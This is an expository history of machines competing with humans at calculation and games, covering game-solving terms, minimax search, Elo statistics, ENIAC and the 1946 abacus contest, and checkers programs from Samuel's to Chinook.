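# Machines That Beat Humans at Games, from Arithmetic in 1946 to Dota 2 in 2017

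## Contests between people and machines: terms and scoring

Since the 1940s, engineers and computer scientists have built machines to compete with people at tasks that reward skill, and have tested them in public contests. The record starts with arithmetic races in 1946. Programs later beat leading players at backgammon, checkers, chess, Go and poker, and in August 2017 a program from the AI company OpenAI beat professional players one-on-one at Dota 2, a fast video game in which heroes fight with magical powers. Writers tend to report that a machine "beat humans" at a game, but that phrase covers several different claims, some much harder to establish than others.

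### Four claims

The weakest claim is that a program won a particular game or match. According to Sturtevant's lecture slides on the history of game programs, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Go program Fuego won an official game on a 9×9 board in 2009 against Zhou Junxun, a professional of the top rank. Fuego was far weaker on the 19×19 board used in tournaments, so the win was weak evidence about Go as professionals play it.

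A program plays at champion level if it is competitive with the best players over many games, winning some and losing some. In this report, a program is superhuman if it is reliably better than the best human players under stated rules. Winning a single match doesn't establish this. The claim must include the rules because a smaller board or a faster clock can change who is better. The paper *Checker is solved* describes programs for chess, checkers, Othello and Scrabble as superhuman but not perfect.

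Perfection requires solving the game, which means proving what result follows from the start if neither side makes a mistake. Researchers distinguish three levels:

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** someone has proved the result, but nobody need know how to achieve it. Hex is a win for the first player, yet on large boards no one knows the winning strategy.
- **Weakly solved:** there is also a strategy that secures the result from the starting position. Checkers belongs here (it is a draw), and *Othello is Solved* (2023) announces the same result for Othello on the usual 8×8 board.
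- **Strongly solved:** the outcome is known for every position that could arise.

A proof can establish what result a player can get without showing which moves to play. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave an example in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He imagined a version of chess in which a player may pass. White can then always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position in which White had no winning move, so Black has none either.

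Solving a game is therefore different from beating people at it. An ultra-weak solution gives no strategy for beating anyone. Even a full strategy may exploit bad players poorly, as Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, noted in a 1953 essay on chess in *The Essential Turing* (2004). If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a perfect player guarantees at least that result but has no particular reason to set the traps that a weak opponent would fall into.

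### Information, chance and time

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player sees the whole state of the game. In a game of hidden information, part of the state is concealed from a player, as an opponent's cards are in poker. Chance is distinct from hidden information. Backgammon players see everything on the board, but dice decide which moves they may make. Games also differ in timing. Chess is turn-based, so the position stays the same while a player thinks, whereas Dota 2 runs in real time, so the other side can act while a player stops to think. Robbins, in *The Games AIs Play*, a review of game-playing programs, also classes Dota 2 as a game with chance and hidden information, which makes it about as different from chess as any game in the sequence.

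These distinctions determine which methods work. If a game has no chance or hidden information, and its rules force it to end, then in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Shannon took this from the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He wrote that two chess players of unlimited intellect would sit down, draw colours, survey the pieces for a moment, and then one would resign or they would agree a draw.

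In poker, by contrast, a player doesn't know which of many possible deals is the real one. A player who always bets strong hands and folds weak ones shows opponents how strong the hand is with each bet. Good play therefore requires what game theorists call a mixed strategy, in which a player facing the same situation chooses among different actions with set probabilities.

### The game tree and minimax

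One can draw a game like chess as a tree with the present position at its root. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, each reply is a further branch, and so on until the game ends. The tree gives a method for perfect play, which Turing spelled out. One labels the final positions as wins, draws or losses for White and works backwards. When White is to move, a position is a win if any move leads to a win, a draw if none does but some move leads to a draw, and otherwise a loss. When Black is to move, the same rule applies with wins and losses swapped.

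Checking every possible line of play works for noughts and crosses but is impossible in practice for chess. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and a reply, and about 10^120 variations over a game of 40 moves. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

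A practical program therefore has to stop looking ahead long before the end of the game. It scores the position it has reached with a rule called an evaluation function, and uses that score in place of a win or loss. In Shannon's example, White's total starts with the textbook values of the pieces (queen 9, rook 5, bishop and knight 3, pawn 1), plus 200 for the king so that losing him outweighs everything else. It loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Black's total is worked out the same way and subtracted, so a positive score favours White. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra bishop and an extra pawn, and White has five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = +1.5, a modest advantage for White.

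An exact function exists for a few games. In Nim, players take matches from piles. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) have two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Engineers built a machine that used this rule, and Westinghouse exhibited it at a New York World's Fair. The machine played Nim perfectly with a very simple mechanism.

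The minimax procedure combines the tree with the scores. The example below uses a tree two moves deep, in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The nine end scores are invented, but they lead to the same three values as Shannon's illustration.

| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
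| B | +9 | −7 | +2 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +3 | −6 | −6 |

Move B could lead to +9, the best score for White in the table, but Black moves second and will choose the reply that leads to −7. Each move is therefore worth only the minimum of its row. White plays A because its minimum, +1, is the highest. A deeper search works back from the ends of the tree to the root, taking the minimum on Black's turns and the maximum on White's.

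Shannon saw two weaknesses before anyone had run such a program. The first is the number of positions to score. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion, which takes more than 16 minutes per move at a microsecond each. By contrast, in an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot that Shannon cites, one chess master considered 44 positions in total. (Later programs saved much of the work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot affect the choice.) The second weakness is that a score taken in the middle of an exchange is meaningless. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White's nine-point lead will last only one move. Shannon wanted the machine to follow captures and checks until the position went quiet, and only then to score it.

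### Programs that learn

Shannon picked the numbers in his function by hand, and he thought the main weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. Most of the later programs get at least some of their numbers from training.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing described a machine in which a reward signal raises the probability of repeating whatever led up to it and a punishment signal lowers it. In a game, the obvious reward is the result, but it arrives only at the end and does not show which moves were responsible for it. Many programs therefore learn a value function, an evaluation function that is learned from experience and estimates the future reward to expect from a given position.

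A neural network is a common way of storing such a function. It consists of many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear rule. Training adjusts the weights, which can number in the millions. In a game program, the network may score positions, suggest moves, or both.

In self-play, a program trains by playing against copies of itself. This gives it an endless supply of opponents at about the right level and requires no human games. According to Sturtevant, the Othello program Logistello tuned 1.5 million parameters this way. The risk is that the program never faces a strategy its copies don't use.

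Imitation learning trains a program on recorded human play to predict what a person would do in a given position. This can produce sensible play quickly. But because the program is trained to match people, imitation alone gives little reason to expect it to play much better than the people it copies. Builders often use imitation first and then reinforcement learning.

### Ratings, and what a short match proves

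Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Equal ratings give E = 0.5. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. Only the difference between the ratings counts, so a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who earned their ratings against one another. If a program has played only other programs, its rating can't be reliably compared with human ratings.

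The formula gives an average over many games, but famous matches have usually been short. Suppose two equally strong players play six games, none of which can end in a draw. A given player wins at least four games in 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 of the 64 equally likely sequences of results, or 34%. The opponent has the same chance, and the match is tied the rest of the time. So more than two-thirds of such matches produce a winner even though the players are equally strong.

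A slightly weaker player, with a 45% chance of winning each game (a deficit of about 35 Elo points), still wins a six-game match 26% of the time, against 44% for the stronger player. Draws don't solve the problem, because two equal players who draw half their games each still have a 39% chance of winning the match. Distinguishing a true 55% chance of winning each game from an even 50% takes about 400 games, assuming no draws and a margin of two standard errors. Hardly any champion will play that many. Sturtevant gives the number of games needed for statistical significance as the reason a match against a champion could not settle the standing of the backgammon program TD-Gammon.

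In August 1997, Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. If two players were equal and games could not be drawn, a given player would win all six games in one match out of 64 on average, so the result is fairly strong evidence that Logistello was better.

This arithmetic assumes that the games are independent, which can be badly wrong when a machine is playing. Shannon saw that a program which always makes the same move in the same position can lose the same game repeatedly to anyone who has beaten it once. He proposed letting it choose at random among moves of nearly equal value. Replaying a won game is an example of an exploit, a strategy that beats a particular program through a flaw in its play and might fail against a good human. A program can have an excellent rating and still be vulnerable to an exploit, because the rating averages over opponents who mostly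 haven't found it.

### Why researchers chose games

Shannon thought that computer chess was "perhaps of no practical importance", but he wanted to use it to help solve other problems, such as telephone routing, translation and logical deduction. Chess suited him because its rules and goal are sharply defined, it is neither trivial nor too hard, and its separate squares and moves fit a digital machine. Another reason was that people generally believe chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow what they mean by the word.

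In a 1948 report, Turing considered building a mechanical man with cameras, microphones and wheels, but judged this too slow a route to a thinking machine. Games, cryptography and some mathematics suited a "brain" without a body because they required "little contact with the outside world". He thought learning a language would be the most impressive choice, because it was the most human, but that it depended too much on senses and movement. By 1950 he was recommending both trying abstract activities such as chess and teaching English to a machine with good sense organs.

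Games also offered an agreed scale of human skill, which most intellectual work lacks. Donald Michie, Turing's wartime colleague and later a founder of AI research in Edinburgh, listed the Elo rating system among the reasons chess served AI as the fruit fly had served genetics. A researcher could say how strong a program was, and a rival could check. People can dispute whether that strength was interesting. The linguist Noam Chomsky compared a computer's victory over a grandmaster to a bulldozer's victory at weight-lifting, which amounts to taking the second of Shannon's two options. Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing*, agrees at least that computer chess taught researchers little or nothing about human thought, although Turing had hoped it would.

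### Why the history starts with arithmetic

Arithmetic can be a contest of skill, but it is not a game. Two people adding the same column of figures can race, but neither can make the other's sum harder, so they have no replies to foresee and no tree of moves to search. Shannon made a similar distinction between ordinary computing, which follows a strict procedure to a right or wrong answer, and chess, which requires something like judgement and has moves that range from very good to very bad.

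Histories of the subject still begin with arithmetic, and with some reason. "Computer" was once a job title, and Turing explained digital computers as machines meant to carry out whatever a human computer could do by following fixed rules. Arithmetic was the first mental skill in which machines were indisputably superior. By 1950 Turing took it for granted that slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give away a man pretending to be a machine. The machine's lead was also far larger in arithmetic than the same hardware could achieve in chess. Turing estimated that counting the 30 legal moves in a position might take a man 45 seconds and a machine one second, a much smaller advantage than the machine had in calculating cosines.

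## Arithmetic in 1946: ENIAC and the abacus contest

Two public demonstrations in 1946 seem to support opposite conclusions about whether machines had overtaken people at arithmetic. In February, in Philadelphia, the electronic computer ENIAC calculated the trajectory of an artillery shell in less time than the shell would have taken to land. In November, in Tokyo, a postal worker with an abacus beat an American soldier with an electric calculator by four rounds to one. ENIAC and the electric calculator differed mainly in how much a person had to do during a calculation.

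### ENIAC in Philadelphia

The Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer (ENIAC) weighed 30 tons and contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed it at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering. The US Army needed firing tables, so it paid for the machine. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* describes a firing table as a small booklet attached to a gun that gave the correct angle for a given distance, allowing for things like wind and temperature.

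Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, ran the demonstration for reporters. In a 1974 talk quoted in *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), a study of the press coverage, he recalled telling them that he would add 5,000 numbers. He said the machine finished in one second, before they had looked up, and then took 20 seconds to compute the path of a shell that took 30 seconds to reach its target. Burks was speaking 28 years after the event, but his first figure fits the hardware. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), a history from the Army laboratory that later ran the machine, lists one addition at 200 microseconds, which is 5,000 a second.

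ENIAC added by counting pulses. It had 20 units called accumulators, each of which stored a ten-digit number and could add another number to it. For each decimal place, an accumulator had a ring of ten electronic switches, only one of which was active at a time. The ring worked much like a wheel in a car's mileage counter, but it had no moving parts. To add 3 to a place that stood at 4, another accumulator sent three pulses, which advanced the ring to 7. When a ring passed 9, it sent a pulse to the next ring to carry the 1.

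Calculating the trajectory took more than addition. The usual method splits the shell's flight into short steps. Each step works out the air resistance from the shell's current speed, height and direction, then uses it to find the speed and position a moment later. The process repeats until the shell lands. As Time magazine told its readers, the machine only repeated the four operations of ordinary arithmetic thousands of times.

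Accounts disagree on the date of the press conference. Martin puts it on Saturday 14 February, but that day was a Thursday. The date of the formal dedication is secure, since Weik gives it as 15 February and The Pittsburgh Press' *ENIAC dedicated (2-15-46)* (1946) announced on the 15th that the War Department would dedicate the machine "today". Reporters probably saw ENIAC some time before that, because the papers of the 15th already covered it widely. An unsigned online timeline, *ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer)*, puts the press conference on 1 February, which would fit, though the timeline is a weak source.

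### The human computers

Before ENIAC, human computers did this work. According to Martin, the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory trained about 100 of them at the start of the war, mostly women with college degrees, who worked with desk calculators.

Estimates of how long a person with a desk calculator took to compute one trajectory vary widely. The University of Pennsylvania gives 12 hours, Weik about 20, and Willett, in a popular column, up to 40, while Burks said three days. None explains the difference. The length of the flight can't be the main reason, because Burks was describing a 30-second flight and Weik a 60-second one, which should have taken longer. Some of the gap may come from the units, since three eight-hour working days make 24 hours, which is close to Weik's figure. Willett's 40 hours is a maximum, and the accuracy required may account for some of the rest. If Burks meant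 working days, ENIAC computed a trajectory between 1,000 and 5,000 times as fast as a person did.

Martin cites an estimate that the Army needed 2,000 to 4,000 trajectories for each pairing of a gun and a shell. At Weik's figure of 20 hours each, 3,000 trajectories would take 60,000 hours of work, or 15 forty-hour weeks for a staff of 100. ENIAC would need 25 hours of running time, at 30 seconds per trajectory.

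ENIAC's running time doesn't include the preparation. The machine had no stored program at first, so six women, Kay McNulty, Betty Jennings, Betty Snyder, Marlyn Wescoff, Fran Bilas and Ruth Lichterman, worked out how to break each problem into steps, then set switches and plugged in cables to match. According to New Atlas, this took days, and debugging took weeks. Weik also writes that a new problem required weeks of checking and set-up. In *ENIAC Turns 75*, in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that ENIAC finished its work very quickly and then spent most of its time waiting for people.

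If the Army had wanted to calculate a single trajectory of a completely new kind, a woman with a desk calculator might well have finished before ENIAC. ENIAC's advantage came from repeating one procedure with different starting numbers, which is what a firing table requires. In 1948 engineers modified the machine so that operators could leave the cables in place and select instructions with switches, which made changing problems much quicker.

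### The abacus contest in Tokyo

The US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored the November contest at the Ernie Pyle Theater in Tokyo. Private Thomas Wood, of an Army finance section, had won an earlier competition for the most expert operator of the electric calculator in Japan. He had four years of bookkeeping experience, according to Harold Jackson's report in the *Michigan Daily* (1946). His opponent, Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, was a champion abacus operator at the savings bureau of the Japanese postal ministry.

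The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a rod for each decimal place. On each rod, a bead above the crossbar counts five and the beads below it count one each. The operator adds a number digit by digit from the left, moving beads to update the running total, so the new total is on the board as soon as the last digit is entered. Wood's calculator had a motor to do the adding, but he had to key in each number.

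The fullest record of the abacus contest is a table in Kojima's *The Japanese Abacus* (1954), supplied by the winner, Matsuzaki. The table gives times in minutes and seconds, but no count of correct answers for the addition heats.

| Round | Heat | Matsuzaki (abacus) | Wood (calculator) | Heat won by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 1 | 1:14.8 | 2:00.2 | Matsuzaki |
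| | 2 | 1:16 | 1:53 | Matsuzaki |
| Subtraction: 5 problems | 1 | 1:00.4, all correct | 1:30, all correct | Matsuzaki |
| | 2 | 1:00.8, 4 correct | 1:36, 4 correct | No decision |
| | 3 | 1:00, all correct | 1:22, 4 correct | Matsuzaki |
| Multiplication: 5 problems | 1 | 1:44.6, 4 correct | 2:22, 4 correct | Wood |
| | 2 | 1:19, all correct | 1:20, all correct | Matsuzaki |
| | 3 | 2:14.4, 3 correct | 1:53.6, 4 correct | Wood |
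| Division: 5 problems | 1 | 1:36.6, all correct | 1:48, all correct | Matsuzaki |
| | 2 | 1:23.4, 4 correct | 1:19, all correct | Wood |
| | 3 | 1:21, all correct | 1:26.6, 4 correct | Matsuzaki |
| Mixed problems | 1 | 1:21, all correct | 1:26.6, 4 correct | Matsuzaki |

*The Japanese Abacus, Its Use and Theory*, by Kojima, names Wood as the winner of the first multiplication heat, although both men had four correct answers and Matsuzaki was 37 seconds faster. An online excerpt from the book marks both men "Defeated" in that heat. Several times in the excerpt also differ from the book's by up to five seconds, but never by enough to change who was faster. Jackson, reporting within days of the contest, also wrote that Wood won the multiplication round, so the 4–1 score is probably right. Either Kojima's table has a wrong figure for the first heat or the judges applied a rule that he doesn't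 give.

Kojima's date for the contest, 12 November, also needs correcting to the 11th. He quotes the *Nippon Times* report that civilization "tottered Monday afternoon", and that Monday was the 11th. *The $1 Lightning Calculator* (Lew, 1963) also gives the 11th. *Stars and Stripes* wrote that the abacus had won "yesterday", so the 12th is most likely the date of the newspaper.

The abacus won on speed. Matsuzaki and Wood each got 40 of 45 problems right across the subtraction, multiplication and division heats. Matsuzaki won every addition and subtraction heat by 22 to 45 seconds. A single error or a few seconds decided most of the multiplication and division heats, and with three heats to a round, that is weak evidence of who was better. Kojima himself wrote that the contest had not decisively shown an advantage in those two operations. Matsuzaki said he had been nervous and had made more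 mistakes than he might have otherwise, and allowed that Wood might have felt the same.

Matsuzaki thought that a top-grade abacus operator had a good chance in multiplication and division if the numbers had no more than about ten digits between them. The abacus committee of the Japanese chamber of commerce, which was not neutral, put the break-even point at ten to twelve digits and conceded that every further digit favoured the machine. Extra digits add more work on the abacus than on the calculator. Multiplying two five-digit numbers on an abacus takes up to 25 small products, one for each pair of digits, and multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes up to 100. The calculator's operator keys in only ten digits in the first case and twenty in the second. Addition involves no such products, so the machine can do little for its operator except carry.

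### Comparing the two machines

In his best addition heat, Matsuzaki added 50 numbers in about 75 seconds, or two-thirds of a number per second. ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in one second, so it was roughly 7,500 times as fast as Matsuzaki and about 12,000 times as fast as Wood in the same heat. Even in 1952, when the master operator Yoshio Kojima added ten ten-digit numbers in 13.6 seconds using an imagined abacus, ENIAC's rate was still about 6,800 times his.

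The ratio somewhat overstates ENIAC's advantage. Matsuzaki had to read 50 different numbers from a page. ENIAC's accumulators could store only 20 numbers, and new data came in through a mechanical card reader, so Burks's 5,000 numbers were probably a few numbers added repeatedly. Timing ENIAC from the moment someone handed over a printed list would have made the ratio much smaller.

Still, Wood's machine did differ from ENIAC, mainly because Wood had to key in every number before the motor could use it. Fifty numbers of three to six digits take about 225 keystrokes, so a faster motor would barely have helped him. ENIAC passed the result of each step directly to the next without an operator, so the whole calculation ran at electronic speed. Trajectory calculations suit such a machine particularly well, because nearly all the numbers they use are ones the machine has just computed.

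Lew's article, published 17 years after ENIAC, blurs this distinction. It calls the abacus the fastest calculating machine ever devised and Wood's calculator an "electric computer," although Matsuzaki beat a soldier who was typing the numbers in by hand.

A popular story about Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer of mental arithmetic, has a similar problem. In the usual version, she found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds in Dallas in 1977, while a Univac computer took 62. That version leaves out what the 62 seconds covered, so the comparison is best treated as an anecdote, but its plausibility can be checked with arithmetic.

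If the root is a whole number, the length of the 201-digit number confines it to between about 496 and 548 million, so there are only nine digits to find. The last digit of the long number gives the last digit of the root, because a 23rd power always ends in the same digit as the cube of its root. If the long number ends in 7, for example, the root ends in 3. The leading digits of the root can be found from the leading digits of the long number using logarithms. Doing this mentally is still an extraordinary feat, but it doesn't require working through all 201 digits.

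A computer could start from the same range and halve it 26 times, each time raising a trial root to the 23rd power, which takes seven multiplications. That makes 182 long multiplications. A large computer of the 1970s could do a single multiplication in microseconds, so it should have needed a few seconds at most. If the Univac really took 62 seconds, most of that time probably went on something other than arithmetic, such as loading the program or the number. Devi may well have answered before the computer did, but the story is poor evidence that she calculated faster.

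### The "electronic brain"

Martin examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, mainly by their headlines, and sorted the words they used for ENIAC. "Brain" and "robot" recur, along with claims that the machine was intelligent or infallible. The *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Others were sober, such as the *New York Times*, which wrote of an "electronic computer" that might speed up engineering.

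Martin argues that these headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, and points to surveys from 1963 to 1991 in which a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. The study establishes what was in the headlines but is much less convincing about their effect, since the articles came from one archive and people could get the idea from many other sources, including films and the computers themselves.

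Several people who knew the machines objected at the time to calling them brains. Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and mathematician who had tested ENIAC, described it in *Nature* that October as a "calculating machine". When the London *Times* followed with an article headed "An Electronic Brain", he wrote to complain, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading and the machine no substitute for thought. When a school student asked Mauchly about doing algebra by computer, he replied that the machine could do only arithmetic and that somebody first had to work out which arithmetic it should do. He concluded that faster machines would increase the country's need for people with good mathematical training.

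There was some reason for the word "brain", though. The Nishina Memorial Foundation's *電子計算機の得手と不得手* (2020), a Japanese lecture from about the 1960s on what computers do well and badly, recalls that people had long thought calculation required high intelligence. When Blaise Pascal built an adding machine in the seventeenth century, it shocked philosophers for the same reason that ENIAC shocked newspaper readers. Pascal wrote that his machine came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it did suggested it had a will.

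ENIAC undermined the assumption that a skill which is hard for people must require general intelligence. Its superhuman arithmetic had large consequences wherever people already knew the procedure and lacked only the time to carry it out. *Time* magazine gave the example of aircraft designers, who could predict air drag in theory but built models and tested them in wind tunnels because the calculations took too long.

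ENIAC's speed implied much less about skills without a known procedure, such as chess. Shannon's search of three moves for each side meant scoring about a billion positions. Even at one addition per position, ENIAC would have needed 55 hours to choose a move, and someone would still have had to define what makes a position good.

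## Checkers: from Samuel's learning program to Chinook

Shannon's method left two problems. A machine had too many positions to search, and somebody had to define what made a position good. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on both in checkers (draughts in Britain), because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. Each side starts with 12 men, which move one square diagonally forwards. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backwards. Players capture pieces by jumping over them, and must do so if they can. A player with no legal move loses.

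### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program that scored a position as a weighted sum. Each term was the difference between the two sides on one feature, such as mobility or control of the centre. The program used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 and replaced those that proved unimportant.

Samuel fixed one further term, the piece count, in which a king was worth one and a half men. Without it, the program might have settled on a feature that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then have agreed perfectly from move to move but been useless for choosing between moves.

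The program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It then chose a move by minimax, usually within about 30 seconds.

Samuel reasoned that a score found by looking ahead is more reliable than one taken directly from the board. At each turn, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with a new score from look-ahead. If the new score was lower, the old position had been worse than it seemed, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had counted against it. Researchers later developed this idea of correcting an earlier estimate with a later one into temporal-difference learning.

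The program adjusted the weights indirectly, through a correlation it kept for each term. This was a number between −1 and +1 that recorded how often the term's sign had matched the sign of the change in score. After a match, the correlation moved 1/N of the way towards +1, and after a mismatch it moved 1/N of the way towards −1. N started at 16 and rose with experience to at most 256.

Suppose the saved score was +40 and look-ahead now gives +10, a change of −30. Mobility and centre control both have a correlation of 0.20, with N at 16. Mobility had contributed a negative amount to the saved score, so its sign matches the change:

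new correlation = 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)/16 = 0.25

Centre control had contributed a positive amount, so it moves the other way:

new correlation = 0.20 − (1 + 0.20)/16 = 0.125

The program then turned each correlation into a weight that was a power of two. In the list Samuel printed after 42 games, the exponent is proportional to the correlation. The top term, with a correlation of 0.45, had a weight of 2^18, and a term with a correlation of 0.10 had a weight of 2^4. His description of the rule gives different exponents, so this example follows the list. If the top term stays at 0.45, mobility and centre control both start with a weight of 2^8, or 256. Mobility then rises to 2^10, or 1,024, and centre control falls to 2^5, or 32.

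For self-play, Samuel ran two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case small changes could no longer improve it.

Learning was fast but erratic. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed. One cause was that new terms gained large weights on too little evidence. In a second series of games, Samuel introduced new terms a quarter as often and made other changes, and learning became much steadier.

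By the end of the first series, people were calling the program a better-than-average player, although it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner. Samuel concluded that a program could learn to beat its author after eight to ten hours of machine time. This was a remarkable result for machine learning, but beating Samuel didn't require strong checkers, as he later admitted that he was not a very good player.

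### The Nealey game

In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* called him "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". But Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who later led the Chinook project, wrote that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and that no recognised master had ever won it (reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*). Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, put his highest level one class below master. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

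The game was not especially good either. Schaeffer later analysed it with Chinook and found that it was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program get a king without giving up anything in return. The program made a mistake on move 25 that gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending.

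In a rematch the following year, Nealey posted his moves to IBM on cards. He won one of the six games and drew the other five. The program did worse against the world champion, Walter Hellman. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reports that in 1965 Hellman won all four games they played by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. In Schaeffer's accounts, the program lost all eight games, four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Those accounts differ on whether this was in 1965 or 1966. Samuel wrote his version closer to the event, but in both versions the program was far from championship standard.

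The public, however, concluded from the 1962 game that computers had mastered checkers or soon would. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 1979 Richard Restak's book *The Brain: The Last Frontier* called an improved version of Samuel's program "virtually unbeatable". The best results of the 1970s actually belonged to a program from Duke University, which lost an informal match to the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in 1977 with one win, two losses and two draws.

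Samuel never claimed to have solved checkers, and he apologised privately for the confusion. But most researchers moved to chess, and the misunderstanding persisted after his death. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why Canada's research council had refused to fund his work on checkers, an official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

### How Chinook worked

Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta had started Chinook in 1989. Schaeffer and Lake attribute its strength to four parts:

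- **Search:** Chinook looked at least 19 moves ahead on average, again counting each side's moves separately, and often 30 or more in critical lines.
- **Evaluation function:** It added 25 weighted features, with separate weights for four phases of the game. The programmers chose the features and weights by hand after long discussions with a checkers expert.
- **Opening book:** It stored 60,000 opening positions, mostly from published analysis, which the team had checked by computer. The checks corrected hundreds of errors in the literature.
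- **Endgame databases:** It could look up the correct result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, about 444 billion positions in all.

Chinook did not use Samuel's main idea, learning the evaluation weights. Its team tried several ways of setting them automatically, including neural networks, but none worked as well as tuning them by hand.

A database gives the exact result of a position, which an evaluation function can only estimate. A program builds the database by retrograde analysis, working backwards from the end of the game. It starts from the rule that a player who has no pieces or no legal move on their turn has lost. The program then lists all 120 positions with one piece, all 6,972 with two, and so on. For each number of pieces, it goes through the list repeatedly and labels positions as Turing labelled the game tree. A position is a win if at least one move wins, and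 a loss only if every move loses.

When each side has only one king, a player who can jump the opposing king wins, because the capture leaves the opponent with no pieces. A player loses if every available move lets the opponent jump the king. These results may settle other positions on the program's next pass through the positions. When a pass settles nothing new, the remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force a win from them. The program can then add another piece, since any capture leads to a position in a smaller database that it has already finished.

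The databases are especially useful in checkers because captures are forced. Exchanges quickly clear the board, so a search from the middle of a game can reach positions with known results. Sturtevant describes a position that people had regarded as a win for about 100 years, until a single lookup in Chinook's database showed that it was a draw. But after the 1992 match described below, the team found errors in some of the databases, and Chinook had been lucky not to lose the first game because of them.

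### The matches against Tinsley

*Checker is solved* counts three losses by Marion Tinsley, the world champion, between 1950 and 1991. In 1990 Chinook finished second to him in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for his title. The American and English federations refused to let a computer play for a human championship. Tinsley resigned his title and signed a contract to play Chinook anyway. According to Schaeffer, the federations hastily created a "Man-Machine" championship for the match.

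Tinsley beat Chinook 4–2, with 33 draws, in London in August 1992. Chinook was ahead until its team had to resign a drawn game, which levelled the match at 2–2. According to Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992), Tinsley then won the 25th game and, after 13 more draws, the 39th. He earned three of his wins on the board, and the other came from the resignation. With only six decisive games, the score is weak evidence that Tinsley was better.

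The rematch began in Boston on 15 August 1994. Chinook was now much stronger, with a faster computer, more endgame positions and about 12 times as many opening positions. After six draws, Tinsley felt unwell and resigned both the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995.

| Date | Opponent | Chinook's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | Tinsley (exhibition) | 0 | 1 | 13 |
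| August 1992 | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994 | Derek Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994 | Don Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley (unfinished) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995 | Don Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Chinook therefore became champion without winning a game in the title match. The six draws are almost no evidence of which player was stronger, because the two had also drawn 33 of their 39 games in 1992, and Tinsley's illness means that even those six may not have been a fair test. Chinook had improved since 1992 and had plausibly overtaken him, but he died before anyone could test this.

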